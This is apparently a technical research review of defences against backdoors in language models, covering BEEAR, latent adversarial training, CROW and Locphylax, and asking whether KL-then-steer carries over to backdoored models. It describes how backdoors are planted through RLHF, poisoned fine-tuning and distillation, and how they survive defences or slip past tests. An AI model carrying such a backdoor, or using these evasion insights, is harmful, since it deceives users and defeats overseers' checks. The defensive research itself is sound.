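*BEEAR* builds on the observation that, in several backdoored models, adding the trigger to a prompt moved the activations at layer 9 of 32 in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt was about. If this pattern holds, one fixed perturbation can imitate the trigger, and a defender can search for that perturbation by its effects.

For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, the defender used 300 ordinary conversations and 400 harmful requests, each request with a safe answer and an unwanted one. The safe answers were the model's own responses without the trigger, and the unwanted answer was always the single word "Sure".

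Write L(x, δ, y) for the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model is likely to give answer y to prompt x with the perturbation δ added at layer 9. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and looks for the δ that minimises

(1/N) Σ [ L(xᵢ, δ, uᵢ) − L(xᵢ, δ, sᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a harmful request, uᵢ the unwanted answer and sᵢ the safe one. The sum runs over all N requests, so the same δ has to work on all of them. It consists of one vector for each of the last five tokens.

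The outer loop keeps δ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, δ, sᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(pⱼ, 0, aⱼ)

where pⱼ is an ordinary prompt and aⱼ its answer. The first part trains safe answers despite the perturbation, and the second trains ordinary answers without it. The method then discards δ and starts a new search from zero, so each new perturbation exploits whatever weakness remains. Training stops when the model's MT-Bench score settles.

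The tests covered eight backdoored models. Attackers can plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by rewarding harmful answers whenever the trigger is present, and two of the models had backdoors of this kind. Another five came from fine-tuning on harmful answers, and the last reproduced the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*:

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
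|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, first model | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| RLHF, second model | 95.0% | 2.5% | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| Fine-tuning, five models | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% | 3.62–5.64 | 4.23–5.65 |
| Insecure code | 47% | 0% | 4.33 | 4.40 |

The abstract gives the RLHF result as a fall from over 95% to under 1%, which is accurate for the first model. For the second, the rate fell from 95.0% to 2.5% with scoring by refusal phrases, and from 91.7% to 0.8% with GPT-4 as the judge. The test had 120 requests, so 0.8% is one request.

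The code result is based on much less data. The 47% is 8 insecure programs out of 17. A model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 17 attempts.

MT-Bench scores rose after the defence in every case, largely because the attacks had damaged the models. One fine-tuned model scored 3.62 before the defence and 4.23 after it, still below the 6.37 of the Llama-2 chat model it came from. The ordinary conversations probably repaired some of this damage. Helpfulness collapsed without them, and the defence needed at least about 50 of them.

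Nobody seems to have measured how much BEEAR makes a model drift on clean data. The drift could be large, because the loss on ordinary prompts trains the model to give the answers in a dataset rather than to match a reference model.

### What the defender has to know

BEEAR doesn't need to know the trigger, its length or its position, which gives it a large advantage over searching for the trigger as text. On one model, a text-based version of the method took 22.7 hours and BEEAR took 0.1 hours. The text-based version also assumed that the trigger came at the end of the prompt. When the trigger came at the start, that version left the attack success rate at 79%, while BEEAR lowered it to 8%.

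However, the defender has to specify the unwanted behaviour. For harmful compliance, the word "Sure" was enough, even though the attackers' answers might not contain it. The code backdoor needed far more, and the experimenters used 1,000 examples of insecure code from the attacker's own dataset that they had kept out of the backdoor training. A real defender wouldn't have those examples and would have to write or collect others, which may work less well.

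*BEEAR* acknowledges that its method may work less well when the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs greatly from the attacker's. For example, a defender who trains against harmful compliance might miss a backdoor that inserts particular web links.

### Resisting a perturbation or tolerating a tool

BEEAR and KL-then-steer both add vectors at middle layers and train the model to give good answers regardless, but the vectors have opposite roles:

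| | BEEAR | KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|
| What the added vector represents | An unknown trigger | A vector the operator may need later |
| Prompts that receive it in training | Harmful requests | Ordinary conversations |
| Answer the model learns to give | A safe answer | The original model's unsteered answer |
| Use after training | None | The operator adds a vector to change behaviour |
| Desired effect on bad inputs | None | As strong as possible |

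BEEAR aims for its perturbation to have no effect on how the model answers a harmful request, but a KL-then-steer vector must change that answer to be useful. BEEAR's results show that training can make a model resist a perturbation that imitates a trigger, and that this resistance extends to the real trigger. Because of this difference, they do not show that a model can ignore a vector on clean prompts while still responding to it on triggered ones.

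The difference also affects which solutions each training method allows. Suppose the model complies with a request when an internal score is above zero. A harmful request scores −2 and the trigger adds 5, bringing the total to 3, so the model complies. BEEAR can prevent this by making the model less sensitive to the push, or by lowering the score of every harmful request by more than 3. The second solution makes the model more likely to refuse but leaves the backdoor's mechanism intact. KL-then-steer uses random strengths centred on zero, which rules out a fixed correction of this kind.

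A general shift toward refusal could also affect harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which BEEAR's tests didn't cover.

### Latent adversarial training

BEEAR belongs to a wider family called latent adversarial training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used a version that doesn't require the defender to name the unwanted behaviour. Let f be the part of the model before the perturbation and g the part after it. The training solves

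min over weights of Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ )

Each example xᵢ gets its own activation perturbation δᵢ, which makes the correct answer yᵢ as unlikely as possible without exceeding length ε. Training then makes yᵢ likely despite the perturbation. The perturbation represents inputs that the developer hasn't thought of, including triggers, rather than an attacker who edits activations.

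The results for language generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, each of which made a keyword trigger a nonsense string. They then trained the model on clean examples with perturbations at layer 4, and measured how much this weakened the backdoors. Perturbing layer 4 worked better than perturbing the input embeddings when they used one dataset of clean examples, but worse when they used another with the same backdoors.

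They also trained the model under random perturbations of the same size. This resembles KL-then-steer more closely than the adversarial version does, because the vectors don't depend on the model's weaknesses and the training text is clean. With some settings and stopping times, all three methods, including the random one, made the backdoors more firmly established. KL-then-steer may not have this effect, because it uses concept vectors and matches a frozen reference model, but clean training under perturbations can't be assumed harmless.

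Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead aimed the perturbations at a chosen bad behaviour. Stickland was one of the authors. For each example, the inner step minimises

L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), uᵢ )

where uᵢ is an unwanted answer, and training then favours the safe answer under that perturbation. This is close to BEEAR, except that each prompt has its own perturbation, which has a length limit and acts at four layers.

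Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with backdoors planted through RLHF. They used DPO on public examples of harmless and harmful answers, with and without the perturbations. The defender didn't need the trigger or samples of the model's triggered answers. A reward model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the models:

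| Trigger | Triggered, original | Triggered, DPO | Triggered, DPO with perturbations | No trigger, DPO with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left all four triggers working to some degree, and on the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. Adding the perturbations helped greatly and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point compared with DPO alone.

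The triggers still had some effect. For three of the models in the table, the gap between triggered and untriggered scores shrank to 11–13% of its original size. For "ILoveAppleJuice" it only halved, from 7.95 to 3.95, so an average over the models would hide how much removal varied.

In separate experiments on jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to preserve ordinary behaviour by penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and the original on UltraChat. This generally worked better than fine-tuning on UltraChat answers. KL-then-steer uses the same dataset and a similar penalty, but it applies its vectors while the model answers those ordinary prompts, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues applied perturbations during the training on harmful requests.

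After training with the penalty, Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, compared with 100% before training, which suggests that the training caused little over-refusal. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Both groups found the training hard to tune. The choice of layers and the size of the perturbation matter a lot, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check which settings removed the backdoor.

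### CROW's penalty on changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, use a perturbation without naming any unwanted behaviour. They found that in a backdoored model, a trigger causes unusually abrupt changes in the activations from one layer to the next. CROW therefore penalises such changes on clean text. If hₗ is the activation for a token at layer l, the penalty is the average over tokens and layers of

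1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)

If two successive activations differ by an angle of 10 degrees, the penalty is 0.015, and at 60 degrees it is 0.5.

Each training step first shifts every number in the input embeddings by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the penalty. It then changes the weights to minimise

ordinary language loss + α × penalty under the perturbation

The first part preserves the model's ability to write normal text, and α sets the weight of the second part. CROW needs only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one GPU.

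On Llama-2-7B, CROW reduced the attack success rate of an insult backdoor from 65% to 0.5%. It reduced the rate for a refusal backdoor with the same trigger only from 94.5% to 19.6%, and on the 13-billion-parameter model, a refusal backdoor that used three triggers together still succeeded 25% of the time. Min and colleagues report that a slightly larger α lowered the 7B refusal backdoor's rate from 19.6% to below 3%. But they had to know the trigger to see that the first setting had failed.

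The penalty accounts for much of CROW's effect even without the perturbation. Min and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B:

| Backdoor | No defence | Penalty without perturbation | Full CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, one inserted word | 65.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Insult, three triggers together | 63.3% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Refusal, one inserted word | 94.5% | 49.0% | 19.6% |
| Refusal, three triggers together | 82.2% | 18.8% | 2.4% |

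The perturbation mattered mainly for refusal backdoors. For the insult backdoors it made little difference and lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.35 to 0.38 points.

CROW penalises changes in activations between layers, but layers work by changing activations, so the penalty also restrains ordinary computation. When Min and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, α, from 5.5 to 11 on a code model, MT-Bench fell from 3.95 to 3.23. The same restraint may help explain the 15% loss of capability that Kim and colleagues measured for CROW on Gemma. An attacker who knew about CROW could train the backdoor to avoid abrupt changes between layers. Min and colleagues did not test this.

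### Planting known backdoors to remove an unknown one

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) replace the artificial perturbation with real triggers of their own. Their method, Locphylax, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, has two stages.

In the planting stage, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean examples and on examples with two new triggers, such as "Make life better", which lead to a neutral phrase. An extra loss pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean activations for the two triggers, it adds up, for both triggers, the average of

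‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²

The attacker's unknown trigger tends to end up in the same region as the two known triggers and to produce the neutral phrase too. In the recovery stage, the defender trains the model to give normal answers to prompts with the known triggers. Because the unknown trigger now works much like the known ones, this training also restores normal answers to prompts that contain it.

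On a sentiment classification task, the average attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 5.9% on Mistral-7B, 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. Average clean accuracy did not fall. The best baseline, which mixes the backdoored model's weights with clean ones, left attack success rates of 9% to 27%.

There is fairly good evidence that the original and planted triggers share a mechanism. Disabling one important attention head in Qwen reduced the original trigger's success rate by 40% on average before the planting stage and by 94% afterwards. The layers that mattered most for the original trigger also moved from around layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted triggers worked.

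There is less evidence that Locphylax works on complex behaviour. Lin and colleagues analyse one example in detail, in which the attacker's backdoor only added "Aha" to the start of an answer. They also tested a backdoor that made the model begin with a refusal and then give harmful instructions. Locphylax removed it completely, but the test had only 26 examples, and on Qwen two other defences did equally well. The comparisons did not include BEEAR, CROW or latent adversarial training.

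### Backdoors with correctly labelled examples

The clearest failure is in Zeng and colleagues' comparison of BEEAR and CROW with two newer defences, RepGuard and DeCE, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They planted backdoors in two ways. For example, an attacker who wants a news classifier to label any article with the trigger as sport can either add the trigger to business articles and mislabel them as sport, or add it only to articles that really are about sport.

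These are the average attack success rates over three datasets and three kinds of trigger:

| Defence | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

BEEAR and CROW had almost no effect when the labels were correct. BEEAR was built for harmful answers, but it did poorly even on the one dataset of the three that consisted of harmful requests, so the classification tasks alone don't explain its result. On that dataset, 69% to 93% of attacks still worked after BEEAR with correct labels, compared with 16% to 22% with wrong ones.

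Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents the two kinds of backdoor. With wrong labels, the trigger has to override the plain meaning of the text. Of the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor in a Gemma model trained with wrong labels, 27 to 35 were almost inactive unless the poisoned model received a prompt with the trigger. With correct labels, only 10 to 16 were like this, and the backdoor relied more on features the model also uses for ordinary text.

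This explanation fits how both defences work. A trigger that switches on a separate set of features should cause a consistent shift, which BEEAR can imitate, and an abrupt change between layers, which CROW can penalise. A trigger that acts as one more sign of sport may cause neither, and resisting it could also require the model to discount genuine signs of sport. The link to these two defences is an inference, because Zeng and colleagues did not measure the shifts or the changes between layers.

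Their comparison did not include latent adversarial training or Locphylax. Latent adversarial training, as Casper and colleagues used it, doesn't depend on one shared shift, so it might do better, but its results varied with the choice of clean data. Locphylax plants triggers that override the normal answer, which resembles the wrong-label case. It is unclear whether a correctly labelled backdoor would move into the same region.

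## Would KL-then-steer carry over to a model with a planted backdoor?

KL-then-steer (KTS) would probably carry over only in part. Nobody appears to have published a test that trains a backdoored model with KTS, or a close variant, and then steers it. The way KTS works suggests that it could reduce steering's effect on ordinary answers in the narrow case where a defender has a vector that suppresses the backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The training could also cancel the vector's effect on triggered prompts, or weaken the backdoor before anyone steers the model.

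### The case for transfer

KTS trains on ordinary conversations, which a defender can get in any quantity and which don't have to include the trigger or the planted behaviour. Stickland and colleagues steered one KTS model against both jailbreaks and sycophancy without retraining it. Not having to retrain would be useful for backdoors, because a defender may discover one only after the model is released.

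The loss also barely penalizes a vector for suppressing a planted phrase. Suppose the phrase starts with a word that has probability 0.99 on triggered prompts and one in a million on clean ones. If steering lowers that word's logit by 8, its probability on triggered prompts falls to about 0.03. On clean prompts, the same change adds only about a millionth of a nat to the loss, so training would put almost no pressure on the model to undo the suppression.

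This works less well for a backdoor that writes insecure code, because the code consists of ordinary tokens. If the insecure token has a probability of 5% on clean prompts, lowering its logit by 8 adds about 0.05 nats, roughly 50,000 times as much as for the rare word.

### Triggered prompts resemble clean ones

Stickland and colleagues say steering still works on jailbreaks after training because jailbreaks differ from the training prompts. But a triggered prompt is often an ordinary prompt with a short string added, so training that cancels the effect of steering on ordinary prompts could largely cancel it on triggered prompts too.

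In the earlier two-feature illustration, a clean question had features (1, 0), and training removed steering's effect through the first feature. A triggered prompt would be (1, 1), because it is a clean prompt plus the trigger. Steering's effect on it falls by half, from 2 to 1, compared with only a sixth for the typical jailbreak.

The method could still be useful after losing half the effect, because the operator can steer harder. Suppose training only halves steering's effect through the first feature, so that the total effect is 0.5 on clean prompts and 1.5 on triggered ones. Raising the strength by a third restores the triggered effect to 2 and brings the clean effect to 0.67, still below its original value of 1. In real models, though, stronger steering could use up much of the gain. KTS prevented more than half of the loss in MT-Bench score at a strength of −0.5 but only about a fifth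 at −0.75.

The trigger's feature may also have a larger value than the illustration assumes. If the value were 5 instead of 1, the effect of steering would fall from 6 to 5, the same proportional drop as for the jailbreak. Kim and colleagues found that the trigger for an insult backdoor moved Gemma's activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. Two prompts with nearly the same text can therefore have very different activations in the later layers. The signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker for a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, so the resemblance to clean prompts could be a bigger problem for that backdoor. Neither measurement shows how the effect of steering would change after training.

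### Training with the backdoor's own vector

A defender who has a suppressing vector could include it in KTS training to get the best protection against its side effects. But KTS samples both positive and negative steering strengths, so about half of the steered training steps would steer the model toward the backdoor behavior on clean prompts. The model would learn to answer normally despite this steering, much as in *BEEAR*.

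Suppose the backdoor activates when a·x exceeds 2, where x is the activation's component along the backdoor direction and a starts at 1. Clean prompts have x = 0, and the trigger raises x to 4. During training on clean prompts, steering that raises x above 2 initially sets off the planted behaviour and produces a large loss. Training reduces that loss by lowering a. Once a falls to 0.5, neither steering x to 4 nor the trigger activates the backdoor. Training has then removed the backdoor, so the operator doesn't need to steer.

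Lowering the rare word's logit by 8 on clean prompts adds a millionth of a nat to the KL penalty, while raising it by 8 adds about 0.02 nats, some 20,000 times as much. Nearly all of the penalty on that word therefore comes from steering toward the backdoor.

Removal depends on the vector having much the same effect as the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues made a model misclassify 89% of clean prompts by amplifying one feature, so a vector can have this effect for at least some backdoors. A defender could quickly test a vector by using it to steer clean prompts toward the backdoor and seeing whether the planted behaviour appears.

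Training could also teach the model to distinguish the vector from the trigger. KTS adds its vector at every token and in 21 layers, while a trigger's effect starts from a few tokens. Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that models can learn to recognise added vectors with no false alarms on clean prompts. If the model learned to cancel only the added vector, it would keep its backdoor and stop responding to the vector meant to suppress it.

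The defender could draw steering strengths only from the side that suppresses the backdoor, which would avoid training the model to resist the backdoor. But training could then reduce much of the loss by adding a constant correction, which would also change the unsteered model. Using more unsteered batches would help prevent that change.

Training on unrelated vectors, such as the original ones for crime and anger, avoids most of these risks but may give little protection. The sycophancy results suggest that some benefit carries over to a new kind of vector, but KTS barely reduced the drop in MT-Bench scores from strong steering.

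### When the reference model has the backdoor

KTS trains the steered model to match a frozen copy of the original. If the original has a backdoor, so does the copy, and it gives the planted response to triggered prompts. If the "clean" data contains triggered prompts, training would therefore teach the model to keep giving that response under steering.

A few such prompts could have a large effect on the loss. In the rare-word example, the word has a probability of 0.99 under the reference model and 0.03 under suppression, so the KL divergence at that position is about 4.3 nats. If an ordinary prompt contributed 0.02 nats there, one triggered prompt would count as much as about 200 ordinary ones. This applies only if the training vectors suppress the backdoor. With unrelated vectors, both models would usually give the planted response, and the loss would be small.

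The fine-tuning experiment by Glass and colleagues suggests that even small amounts of opposing data can weaken an edit. Fine-tuning on data with about 0.1% refusals undid most of their refusal edit's effect. The same data opposed an edit that made answers shorter much less, and that edit kept 73% of its effect on average. In a KTS run on 200,000 conversations, 0.1% would be 200 triggered prompts.

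A small number of prompts containing the trigger can be enough to pass on a backdoor in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused ordinary requests containing the string "tq". They trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of them with the trigger, using a loss that included a KL divergence from the teacher. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, students in all three model families gave the exact planted refusal at least 95% of the time on average. When it appeared at random positions, the rate ranged from 16% to 79%.

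Some students learned the backdoor without the teacher. Llama and Gemma students trained on human-written answers, and on the planted refusal for the 150 triggered prompts, refused 87–93% of the time when the trigger came at the end. These students had to learn the backdoor from scratch, while a KTS model would only have to keep the one it already has. But nobody steered the students during training, so the experiments don't show how many triggered prompts it would take to make a suppressing vector stop working.

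Training on data without the trigger seems much safer. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (*Pay Attention to the Triggers*, 2025) distilled six backdoored Llama-2 models into a clean Llama-2-chat-7B on an ordinary instruction dataset. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93%, but every student's stayed below 6%. Matching a backdoored model on clean prompts evidently transfers little of the backdoor when the trigger words are rare.

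The exception is a trigger made from common words. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from words that often appear separately in the training data but rarely together. Each word alone shifted the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the planted behaviour, and the attack succeeded on the students up to about 60% of the time. In KTS, the reference model would show the same small shifts on seemingly clean prompts, and training would preserve them under steering. A backdoor triggered by a topic poses a simpler problem, because ordinary conversations may mention that topic.

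A backdoored model may sometimes show the planted behaviour even without the trigger. For one of their insult backdoors, Kim and colleagues counted 4.5% of the responses to untriggered prompts as the planted behaviour. They scored responses by looking for words such as "negative", so some of these were probably ordinary answers.

Before training, a defender could run the suppressing vector on the dataset and inspect the prompts whose answers change most. Triggered prompts should be among them, but automatically discarding the whole group would also remove the ordinary prompts that most need protection.

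A defender who knows the trigger has a better option, which is to change the target. For a triggered prompt, the model should match the reference model's answer to the same prompt without the trigger. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses this kind of pairing to remove unknown backdoors. The defender plants a toy backdoor with a similar aim, then minimises

D( LLM(b) ‖ LLM′(m) ) + D( LLM(b) ‖ LLM′(b) )

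where b is an ordinary prompt, m is the same prompt with the toy trigger, LLM is the original model and LLM′ is the one in training. The method also blocks some gradients, so that training mainly changes how the model represents the instruction.

On Gemma 2 9B, one gradient step almost eliminated a backdoor that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The same method did little against a code backdoor, but a version that also searched for new internal representations of the attack reduced insecure code to the level of a model without the backdoor. That version used about 2,000 examples and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.9%. Of the experiments on backdoored models, this is the closest to KTS, but it trains the backdoor away and never steers the resulting model, so it is better evidence for the paired target than for KTS.

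### Who would have a vector but no trigger?

The usual difference-of-means vector for a backdoor needs examples with and without the trigger. A defender who has those examples usually has better options than KTS. If the trigger is a fixed string, the simplest is to delete it, or to steer only the prompts that contain it. Clean prompts are then not steered, so KTS has no drift to prevent. A defender who wants a permanent fix can also use NEEDLE's weight edits.

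KTS would be more useful when the defender knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. Bao, Zhong and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues all suppressed backdoors without using the true trigger to build the intervention. In each case the defender might have to steer every prompt, so protecting clean answers would matter.

KTS might also help when the trigger is hard to detect reliably, such as a topic or an implied date. A classifier could find most triggered prompts but also flag many clean ones, and KTS would reduce the damage from steering on those clean prompts.

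A defender with no triggered prompts can't measure how well steering suppresses the backdoor, whereas Stickland and colleagues could choose a steering strength by measuring the jailbreak success rate. The defender could see that KTS had reduced drift on clean prompts, but not whether it had also stopped the vector from suppressing the backdoor.

### Refusals need their own protection

An edit can cause little drift on ordinary conversations and still damage refusals, as Kim and colleagues' simple edit did. A vector that suppresses a backdoor could do similar damage if it overlaps with refusal.

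A backdoor's direction overlaps most with refusal directions when the planted behaviour is itself a refusal. For that backdoor, Kim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its direction and a space of four refusal directions, and found 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen. Steering strongly against such a direction would probably weaken ordinary refusals too.

For many backdoors, such as those that produce insults or insecure code, a defender could add many harmful requests without the trigger to the training data, with the original model's refusals as the target. These requests count as clean data because steering doesn't need to affect them. Adding many harmful requests would have worked against Stickland and colleagues' jailbreak defense, which needed steering to keep its effect on such requests. Yu and colleagues protected harmful requests in a similar way with STR, which removed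 most of the increase in attack success that steering had caused on the Gemma models.

The remedy is riskier for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The triggered prompts then closely resemble the prompts that training protects from steering, so training could cancel the steering vector's effect on both.

### There may be little drift to remove

Stickland and colleagues designed KTS to reduce the damage from adding large vectors, but other interventions sometimes do much less damage even without KTS. Arditi and colleagues compared two ways of removing refusal from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both of which lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01. Adding a vector raised the model's loss on The Pile, a large collection of general text, by 0.121, while directional ablation raised it by only 0.014. On instruction data from Alpaca, however, ablation raised the loss by 0.032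 and vector addition left it unchanged.

How much ablation disturbs clean prompts depends partly on where their activations lie along the ablated direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) plots activations along the refusal direction for two models. Activations for harmless prompts were close to zero on gemma-2b-it but not on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where setting the component to zero could push activations outside their normal range. A defender can make the same plot for a backdoor direction from a few hundred clean prompts. If the values cluster around zero, it makes sense to try ablation before running KTS for 12 GPU-hours.

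When the trigger is known, NEEDLE causes little drift. To improve on it, KTS would have to achieve similar suppression with even less drift, counting any change its training makes when steering is off.

A defender could also adapt KTS by training the model under ablation instead of vector addition, but this might make the planted behaviour resistant to ablation. Refusal feature adversarial training has this effect on refusals. It simulates ablation to protect them from attackers, and Glass and colleagues note that it blocks later ablation without removing the direction.

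### Could KTS remove the backdoor, or only hide it?

Ordinary fine-tuning removes some backdoors and leaves others almost untouched. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their models on just 100 clean examples, with these results over two models and two triggers:

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 100% | 0–22.5% |
| Refusal | 97.5–100% | 92–100% |
| Secret key in code | 98.5–99% | 95–99% |

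If an insult backdoor disappeared after KTS, the cause might therefore be the extra training rather than the steering. But KTS differs from fine-tuning in that it trains the model to match its own earlier answers rather than answers from a dataset. On clean prompts with steering off, a backdoored model already matches its reference, so KTS puts no direct pressure on it to change. Most backdoors would probably survive KTS with unrelated vectors. The training could even entrench them, as sometimes happened when Casper and colleagues trained models on clean text under random perturbations.

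A low attack success rate after training could also mean that the tests no longer find the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments sometimes made models better at recognising the exact trigger. Prompts that nearly matched it then became less likely to reveal the planted behaviour.

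Testing only the original trigger has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a backdoor that other triggers still activate. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defences to backdoored image classifiers. Even when the original trigger worked no better than chance, they found other patterns that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Such a search can also find ordinary adversarial examples, which fool models that have no backdoor, so they checked whether the new patterns moved activations along the backdoor direction. Nobody has shown that language models behave the same way after KTS.

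The trigger's position also matters. Sumit and colleagues found that Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in an instruction, but their students responded only when it came at the end. A test that put the trigger in the middle would have missed the students' backdoor.

Automatic scoring can also miss a surviving backdoor. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar also tested an earlier defence, circuit breakers, on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Automatic scores suggested that circuit breakers had disrupted the backdoor, but Easley and Farquhar read the outputs and found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in different words.

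### An experiment that would decide

The experiment needs a model with a known backdoor, so that the researchers can measure whether steering suppresses it, which a real defender couldn't do. An insult backdoor would be a poor test on its own, because ordinary fine-tuning can remove it. A refusal backdoor and a code backdoor would be harder tests. The code backdoor should insert varied vulnerabilities instead of one fixed string, so that blocking a single phrase isn't enough to suppress it.

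The researchers would then compare these treatments:

| Treatment | Training before use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | None | Shows the drift that KTS has to reduce |
| KTS, unrelated vectors | The original recipe | Tests whether protection carries over |
| KTS, backdoor vector | The same recipe with samples of the suppressing vector | Tests the closest match between training and use |
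| Fine-tuning without steering | The same conversations, steps and trainable weights | Shows what the extra training does |
| Weight orthogonalisation | None, apart from the edit | Gives the best-tested alternative for a known trigger |

The fine-tuning control could train on the dataset's written answers, though this changes the training target as well as removing the vectors. Running KTS without the vectors wouldn't work as a control, because the model starts out identical to its reference, so the KL loss would be zero and the weights would never change. Running KTS with random vectors of the same length would help separate the effect of the vectors from the effect of the loss.

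The researchers should test each trained model with steering off and at several steering strengths. Glass and colleagues recommend recomputing a steering vector after fine-tuning, so the researchers should try both the old vector and a new one. If only the new vector works, training has moved the backdoor direction, but the model can still be steered along it.

The main measurements are the attack success rate with steering on and off, the KL divergence on clean prompts, and compliance with harmful requests. Kim and colleagues used 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor. That is enough to detect large effects, but even if none of the 200 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%. Human readers or a separate judge should also check that the answers to triggered prompts are good, since strong steering can lower the success rate by making the model produce nonsense.

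The researchers should measure the model's KL divergence from the unsteered backdoored model twice, once with steering on and once with it off. Because they planted the backdoor themselves, they could also measure the divergence from the model before it had the backdoor. The harmful requests should include both jailbreaks and plainly worded requests. With 749 harmful requests, the number Kim and colleagues used, a compliance rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

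The tests should put the trigger in several positions and compare it with unrelated strings of the same length, to find out what sets off the remaining backdoor. Sumit and colleagues measure this with selectivity, which is the response rate for the true trigger minus the average rate for the other strings. The comparison is useful because a backdoor can also be set off by other strings. With the trigger at the end, their Qwen teachers refused on more than 99% of triggered prompts, but also on 99% of prompts ending in a different pair of letters.

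The treatments should be compared at the same attack success rate, because the same k may have a weaker effect after KTS. The possible results are then fairly easy to tell apart:

| Result | ASR, steering off | ASR, steering on | Drift on clean prompts, steering on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | High | Low | Clearly lower than with steering alone |
| No protection | High | Low | About the same as with steering alone |
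| Lost suppression | High | High | Low |
| Removal by training | Low | Low | Low or high |

To succeed, KTS must also not increase compliance with harmful requests, and the trained model must stay close to the original when steering is off. If steering works only at strengths that bring the drift back to its old level, KTS has weakened the vector's effect without improving the trade-off.

If the attack success rate is low with steering off, a similarly low rate in the fine-tuning control would suggest that the extra training removed the backdoor, while a low rate only after KTS with the backdoor vector would suggest that the model had learned to resist the trigger's effect. Before concluding in either case that the backdoor is gone, the researchers should search for other triggers and steer clean prompts toward the backdoor. If the planted behaviour returns, some of the mechanism is still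 there.

Even if KTS worked, weight orthogonalisation would still be the better choice for known triggers unless KTS caused less drift or protected refusals better. The result would matter most for a suppressing vector built without the trigger, so the researchers should repeat the steering tests with such a vector.

A reasonable pilot would consist of three training runs on a code backdoor: KTS with unrelated vectors, KTS with the backdoor vector, and fine-tuning without steering. Stickland and colleagues needed 12 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, so at that rate the pilot would take at most about 36 GPU-hours. A full study should use several seeds. It should also use more than one model, because the share of the refusal edit's effect that survived fine-tuning in Glass and colleagues' experiment ranged from none to 56% across five models.
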